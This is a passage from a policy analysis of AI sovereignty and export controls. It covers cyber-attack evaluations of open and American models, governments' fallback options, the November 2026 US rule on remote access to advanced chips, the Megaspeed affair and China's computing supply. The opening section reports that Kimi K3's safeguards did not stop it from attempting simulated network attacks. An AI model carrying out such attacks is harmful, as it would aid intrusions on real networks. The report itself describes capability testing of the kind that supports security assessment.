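| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
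| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network had no defenders, Kimi K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the network's builders had deliberately left a route through it. CAISI concludes only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has given it access.

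The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A ministry using the public versions wouldn't get that performance, because the safeguards block many requests that look like hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The practical gap may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores, both for security teams that attack their own networks as a test and for criminals.

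The ministry mostly needs to find unknown flaws and repair them, and neither test measures that. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, and the network test rewards breaking in. Woodward and Rogoyski think a model behind the frontier is good enough for much defensive work, including sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first. But they call such a model "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better.

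It is uncertain how quickly open models will catch up. Britain's AISI found the gap on cyber tasks narrower than in 2025, when open models trailed by six to ten months. But its data went only to February 2026, and it warned that open models might not repeat the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mistral Large 4 may have narrowed the gap since then. IO+ reports that the model solved 93 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, another cyber test, and calls this a record for an open model. Epoch AI's October ranking, however, puts GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber work, so the two sources either disagree or measure different skills.

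### How governments could take the fallback away

Once a ministry has copied a model's weights onto its own machines, nobody can switch them off, but Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing newer models. China has had rules for generative AI since 2023, and Compliance Week argues that it could extend them to the release of weights with a few additions. Beijing might do so if hackers used Chinese models against Chinese targets, or if the models became good enough to be worth keeping secret. But restricting releases could weaken the influence that open weights win China abroad, where government projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates already build on Alibaba's Qwen.

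If the releases stopped, existing copies would keep their abilities while attackers' tools improved. A model from 2026 could still summarise documents in 2028, but it would be much less effective at defending against hackers.

Washington could restrict the use of Chinese weights. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, 179 start-up founders and companies wrote to the administration in protest. They wanted stricter rules for models that companies in hostile countries operate remotely, but not for published weights that American or allied organisations run themselves. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement supporting open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington. According to Zhou, the government had not banned the Chinese models by mid-October.

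An American ban would not directly bind a French ministry running Kimi K3 in Paris. But the ministry would probably run it on Nvidia chips, and the US could make avoiding Chinese models a condition of the next chip licence, much as it obtained limits on Chinese technology from the UAE. The ministry would then depend on the US government whether it used an American or a Chinese model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights themselves, with enough chips to run them, instead of relying on a hosted service. Governments should also check the licence terms. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes, and Mistral's licence forbids selling API access to Large 4 without Mistral's permission.

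Relying on Mistral's models carries less political risk than relying on any Chinese release, because neither Beijing nor Washington decides whether Mistral publishes its models. But Mistral still needs American chips, and it could be sold or stop publishing its best models.

### What satellite navigation and encryption can teach

Until 2000 the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate, and it could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as evidence that even close allies will pay for a duplicate when they can't fully trust a promise of access.

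The comparison with Galileo fails because AI changes much faster than satellite navigation. Galileo began offering services in 2016, more than a decade after European governments committed to it, and was still useful because navigation needs had changed slowly. A European frontier model that arrived ten years late would be obsolete. Europe also can't yet build its own leading AI chips, whereas it could build its own satellites. But a model needs far less coordination than a satellite system, and Mistral trained one without waiting for 27 governments to agree.

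People usually conclude from the history of encryption that controls on software fail. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, while Americans could use it freely at home. Researchers published the methods, programmers abroad wrote their own versions, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

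Encryption was much easier to copy than advanced AI, though. An ordinary computer could run it, and a competent programmer could write it from a published description. Kimi K3 takes dozens of expensive chips to run, and nobody can rebuild Mythos from a description without a very large cluster. An encryption program also stayed secure for years, whereas an AI model falls behind within months. Even controls that eventually fail can do serious harm, because an ally shut out for a year misses the period when the model was most useful.

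The weakened software that American companies sold abroad under the encryption controls may be a better guide. In 1995 a French researcher broke the encryption in one of these versions in eight days. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* quotes a warning from Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, that Europe will get only "second tier export versions" of AI if it doesn't build its own. Mensch has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells the alternative, but OpenAI and Anthropic already offer full cyber abilities to a chosen few and a restricted model to everyone else.

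### Choosing between imperfect options

States can protect themselves most cheaply by fixing old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, which most successful attacks still use. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that money spent on these fixes almost certainly buys more security today than money spent on training a model.

For AI itself, local hosting gives a ministry the most control for its money. But a local fallback model that nobody uses will fail when staff need it, because their software, prompts and habits will fit the American model. The ministry would have to switch to the local model regularly, perhaps for a day each quarter, and accept worse results on those days.

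Small states can share the cost of larger machines. ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* reports that companies including Nokia and the Swedish operator Telia plan to connect existing sites across the Nordic and Baltic countries. Shared capacity also needs customers, and Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports industry complaints that few European companies want to rent capacity to train models. The gigafactory tender reserves half the capacity for training, while the experts put actual demand nearer 30 per cent. Public money would cover at most about a third of the project's costs, and according to the same report it pays only for chips. Partners also need to agree beforehand who gets capacity first in an emergency, when an Estonian ministry whose model runs in Finland would depend on the Finnish government.

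Using several suppliers protects a state against one company or government withdrawing. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two, preferably from different producer countries, with an open-weight model in reserve. In practice, choosing different countries means one American and one Chinese supplier, and many allied ministries could not send sensitive data to the Chinese one. Two American suppliers would protect against a company failing or changing its terms, but the US government could stop both with a single order. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells national security agencies to use models from several suppliers.

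None of these replaces access to the best American models, which allies can get only by agreement. They could ask for published criteria, advance warning and an exemption for their own cyber defenders. They could seek these terms in contracts under the existing US programme for selling packages of American chips, models and cloud services abroad, which CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes. American companies would probably support such terms, because a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad and CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* says that the June ban led customers to look for less erratic suppliers.

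Guarantees of access are hard to enforce. A contract with Anthropic can't override an American export order, and a promise from one administration may not bind the next. Some allies have leverage of their own. The Netherlands has ASML, for example, but it could hardly stop exports of the company's chipmaking machines because a model was unavailable for two weeks. An agreed warning period is more realistic. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes' notice in June, and even two days would have given a ministry time to move its most urgent work to another model.

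## Overseas data centres and the rule of November 2026

Chinese AI developers also depend on American technology that they reach over the internet. In November 2026, the US government gave foreign data centres 90 days to obtain a licence if they wanted to keep renting large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. This gave the developers more warning than Anthropic's customers had.

### Renting instead of importing

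Until then, a company in Shanghai could lawfully train a model on Nvidia's B300, a chip it may not import. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent would buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them out. The Shanghai company's engineers would upload their data and code, run the training remotely and download the finished weights. The chips never entered China, and no American rule in force stopped the weights from going there.

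The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing power, like providing access to software on a remote server, was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned chip sellers to treat a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms as a red flag for weapons or military intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag doesn't ban the sale, but it obliges the seller to ask more questions before going ahead.

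Large Chinese companies used this route openly. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance increasingly trained their best models in South-East Asia, according to *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии* (ServerNews, citing the Financial Times). DeepSeek trained its models in China because it had a stock of Nvidia chips. China's ban on sending personal data abroad also kept some work in the country, such as adapting models for Chinese customers.

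Tencent's arrangement was more complicated. Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing software to data centres, agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Osaka and $521 million for 10,000 B300s in Sydney. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* says most of the chips were for Tencent, through an intermediary in Tokyo. Datasection wouldn't name its customer but said the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. Datasection's contract let it withdraw if American rules changed.

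In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat paid around $100 million for 32 racks of servers with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. It had already found a user for them, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* adds that the seller's parent was one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the deal complied with the export rules. Even the suspended American rule on subsidiaries would not have covered the seller, because Inspur owned less than half of its parent.

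The United States keeps some control over chips that are rented abroad, because a tenant can lose access when the contract ends or when Washington changes the rules. Smuggling is illegal and also removes that control, since the customer has the chips in China and can use them without anyone's permission, even for work that a foreign data centre would refuse. But an inspector may not be able to tell at first whether chips are being rented out or smuggled, because a company can buy them for a data centre in Malaysia and later send some to China.

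Chinese companies could also try to buy chips for their own data centres abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that these purchases had required a licence since November 2023, wherever the data centre was, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead says that the Commerce Department had left such purchases possible for a year by not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and that it is unclear how many chips the companies obtained this way. BIS let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

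### The Megaspeed affair

American officials suspected Megaspeed International, a data-centre operator based in Singapore, of sending Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed had split from a Chinese games company in 2023 and soon became a large Nvidia customer. Senator Tom Cotton wrote in October 2025 that it had "recently received billions of dollars of U.S. chips", and the New York Times estimated at the time that it had bought about $2 billion worth.

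Megaspeed's biggest site was in Malaysia, where it had reserved 68.4 megawatts from Bridge Data Centres, enough to power about 34,000 chips at two kilowatts each. ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed* reports that Bridge gave the space to an American company in early 2026, but leaves open what would happen to the Nvidia servers there.

Investigators wanted to know whether chips had gone to China and who really owned Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, Megaspeed needed a licence for every advanced chip, including those that stayed in Malaysia. Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and has denied both smuggling chips and renting computing power to Chinese companies. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, which is widely seen as a Megaspeed affiliate, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state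 of Johor. That may have been an ordinary rental, which would contradict Megaspeed's denial of renting to Chinese companies but not its denial of smuggling.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) says that BIS agents and Singaporean police also inspected a Megaspeed site that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026.

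Other departments wanted Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for a prosecution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they had favoured this "for months, but Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. In a joint statement, Commerce and the Justice Department defended their record against chip smugglers but did not explain the delay.

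Commerce may have been avoiding new listings in general, which is at least as good an explanation as special leniency towards Megaspeed. It had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June that the administration had decided against adding DeepSeek, the Chinese memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*).

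The dispute became urgent when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence agencies reportedly believe to have been a Chinese asset. The two are not related. Beijing denies the spying allegation, and Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not confirmed it. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

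On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Huang back, and announced a committee to oversee export compliance. The board reinstated him six days later. President Trump, who already decided which Nvidia chips could go to China, helped to bring Huang back. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that Trump called into the board meeting and said afterwards, "And I convinced them."

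Commerce put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List the same day. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* says BIS cited a significant risk that the firms would divert advanced computing products. Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months, so the listing mostly affects other suppliers. They now need a licence to send the firms servers, spare parts or software updates, and can expect to be denied one.

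### What the new rule covers

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November, as Trump left for his meeting with Xi, and put it into force three days later. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Agencies rarely say this about their own rules, and the statement suggests that Commerce had lost the wider argument with Bessent.

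A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP, the American measure of processing speed. The restricted countries are China, Macau and 21 others, including Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from one of these countries if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there, so the rule covers Tencent's subsidiary in Singapore.

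| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that fit under 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |
| B300 | About 56,000 | About 214 |

The limit of 757 H100s is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a small buyer each year without a licence. The INF Tech cluster is about seven times the limit, and Datasection's chips in Osaka and Sydney together are about 60 times the limit. Going by the chip hours DeepSeek reported, it would have needed about five months to train V3 on 757 H100s. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a model like the best Chinese one of 2024, but not enough to train a 2026 flagship.

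Lawyers describe the count differently. WilmerHale's summary suggests that BIS adds up everything a data centre rents to restricted companies, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to access for "a company". On the first reading, ten small Chinese tenants could together push a data centre over the limit.

A tenant can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites that operate as one. BIS counts data centres as linked if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this includes digital links between distant buildings. A company could perhaps still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It couldn't use them all for one training run, but it could run separate experiments or answer customers' questions.

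The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. If an operator in Bangkok replaces a Thai tenant with a large Chinese one, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. According to Holland & Knight, the limit also includes computing rented to a customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A broad reading could cover an American developer that uses a foreign data centre to serve Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

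Suppliers must find out for themselves how the data centre checks its customers and whether any of those customers have Chinese owners, and they must keep records. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that even when no licence is needed, the supplier must warn the buyer that renting above the limit later would require one.

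The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and posts. ByteDance could use this exemption for the software that chooses videos for TikTok users, if the data centre does nothing else for ByteDance and the supplier files a report. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

### Five countries and the American exemption

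BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted there. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips, their quantity and their users.

American operators are exempt only from this country licence. The Financial Times has reported that Oracle agreed to lease 100,000 processors in South-East Asia to Tencent. Oracle could bring the chips into Malaysia without a country licence but would still need a licence to rent them to Tencent.

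The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it needs licences for most advanced chips, but BIS applies a presumption of approval, and some named companies need no licence. The Emirates had accepted American conditions in earlier talks. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions among the possible penalties.

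The rule also covers chip factories, which had sometimes unknowingly made banned chips for Chinese designers. A factory now needs a licence to ship an advanced data-centre chip anywhere unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without existing approval face immediate disruption.

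The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips Malaysia could have. Malaysia can now have any number, subject to licences, as long as Chinese companies don't rent too many of them.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act to get this authority, but Congress still hadn't passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". This is reasonable for new chips, because BIS can already block their export and so can attach conditions to it. It is less convincing when a data centre lawfully bought its chips years ago and is only changing tenants.

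BIS also claims that some rentals were never lawful, because a licence was already required if a Chinese company was behind the purchase of the chips or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Tencent was reportedly the only user of the chips in Osaka, so that deal might have been illegal from the start on BIS's reading, even though Datasection said Commerce had approved it.

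A data centre that was already renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies must have a licence within 90 days of 19 November. In the first weeks, operators complained that nobody knew how to apply. In guidance published on 1 December, BIS confirmed that the deadline was 17 February 2027 and said it would decide each request individually (VOA). Operators must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it, and the rule doesn't specify what happens if BIS hasn't answered.

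### Where China's computing power comes from

How much the rule harms Chinese companies depends on what other computing power they can use. The table converts each source into H100 equivalents by total processing performance (TPP) where the figures allow.

| Source | Best estimate | Range | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imported under licence | About 100,000 H100 equivalents | 80,000–110,000 | H200s shipped by 25 October 2026 |
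| Rented abroad | No reliable total | 150,000–400,000 H100 equivalents in two Tencent deals | Reported contracts, not chips known to be running |
| Smuggled | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | All years to the end of 2025 |
| Made by Huawei | 1.6 million chips | 630,000–1.3 million H100 equivalents | Expected output in 2026 |
| Made by other Chinese designers | 1.3 million chips | Up to 1.9 million | Expected output in 2026 |

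The rows can't be added together, because they cover different periods and may overlap. A chip that Megaspeed bought for Malaysia, for example, could be in a rental contract or in the smuggling estimate. The table also omits the H20s and older chips that China bought before the United States restricted them.

The licensed row is based on Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China. Nvidia halted those sales in November. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. These cards are mostly suited to simpler work than training.

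The low figure for rented chips assumes that Oracle's 100,000 processors are as fast as H100s. The high figure assumes that they are B300s, the type most of these data centres use. Even the low figure is more than all the H200s Nvidia had shipped. Including the leases held by Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot would raise it further, but no one has published the size of them all.

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI. Recent prices suggest that smugglers can't meet demand. A B300 rack that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China.

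The figures for Chinese chips come from the Financial Times, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Based on its commonly reported speed, Huawei's 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, or four-fifths that of an H100. Each 910C contains two processor dies, so the estimate is at the high end of the range if each of Huawei's 1.6 million units is a complete 910C, and at the low end if each is a single die. Alibaba and Baidu together were expected to add about a million chips, and Cambricon another 300,000. Total supply could reach 3.5 million, against demand of well over five million.

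Huawei can't simply order more chips, because its main manufacturer, SMIC, has none of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC's older machines have to expose the finest layers of a chip several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Huawei is also still short of high-bandwidth memory, though stocks from before the American ban have helped. Three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the supply of this memory, and CXMT is the most likely Chinese replacement. The June decision not to put CXMT on the Entity List may therefore matter more to Huawei than anything in the November rule.

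About a million of the 3.5 million chips come from factories abroad. If Chinese companies designed those chips, the new checks on designers could reduce that supply.

### The first weeks

Companies reacted before any BIS decision on an application had been reported. Moonshot dropped a $150 million contract for B300 chips in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It had agreed to pay about half in advance, compared with the usual 15 per cent. At late November's prices, the contract would have bought about 21 million hours on a B300. Based on the chips' rated speeds, that is about 26 times the computing that DeepSeek used to train V3.

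The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped server makers such as Dell and Supermicro from shipping its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes a cloud executive who complained of "sheer chaos in the region". Aolani, a Singaporean company that was to supply ByteDance, lost about $500 million of credit when its bankers stopped lending (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Singapore's three big banks began asking data-centre clients to identify the users of their chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *川普收緊晶片出口管制！亞洲資料中心消化算力 找美買家*. An operator that needs loans may give up its Chinese customers even if BIS would have licensed them.

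Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* describes sellers offering thousands of B300s that data centres had bought to serve Chinese companies. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This is weak evidence of a glut, because The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* says the price had already begun to fall in October. The late-November price was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier, so operators will probably find other tenants.

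Reports of delays at Chinese developers come from unnamed people. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November, but released a smaller model on 23 November instead. The rule can't explain much of the delay, since it took effect only on 19 November. But the source who partly blamed anti-distillation safeguards for the delay also told Reuters that the computing restrictions could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later (The Business Times).

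Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with the company expects the six-month gap between releases to grow to a year or more if Moonshot loses all its computing abroad. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models*, which summarises the Reuters report, says Kimi K4 might then not arrive until around the middle of 2027. This forecast is for a complete loss of overseas computing, which had not happened. Moonshot did not comment.

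### Will it bind, move the demand or help Huawei?

The rule's effect depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants. BIS has promised to judge each case individually but has not said by what standard, and in the spring it approved hundreds of thousands of H200s for China. It would also have to identify tenants who hide their involvement. Datasection dealt with Tencent through a Tokyo company, reportedly to protect data, and a less honest operator could use such an intermediary to conceal a customer.

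Besides inspectors, the rule relies on Nvidia, the server makers and the banks, which have much more to lose than a small data centre does and can each stop a project by asking for documents. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to give at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

Chinese AI companies now gain less by moving their computing to another country. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, including clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips, but the limit applies there too, and 8,000 B200s would exceed it 24 times over. An operator with no Chinese tenants still needs a licence in Malaysia but not in Japan, so the rule could send data centre investment elsewhere without giving China any more computing power.

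TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'* reports Jensen Huang's objection that restrictions win Chinese chipmakers government support and speed up their development. Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, which fits his prediction. But before the rule, Chinese chipmakers already had more orders than they could fill. Although extra demand can raise their prices and attract investment, it doesn't give SMIC an ultraviolet machine or Huawei more memory this year.

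The rule may help Huawei more with software. Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, and a system that keeps failing wastes much of that time. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia's. A developer who can rent B300s has little reason to spend months fixing such faults. Without that option, more Chinese engineers will work on fixing them, and every company that uses Huawei's chips will benefit.

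Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen at first, while China becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Chan's forecast seems the most likely outcome, and under it the United States would give up some of its future leverage, because a Chinese developer that has moved to Huawei no longer has a lease that Washington can cancel.

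Washington could also trade the restriction away, as it did with the H20. The trade truce with China runs out on 10 January 2027, five weeks before data centres need their licences. If the two governments negotiate an extension, dropping the restriction would be an obvious request for Beijing to make.
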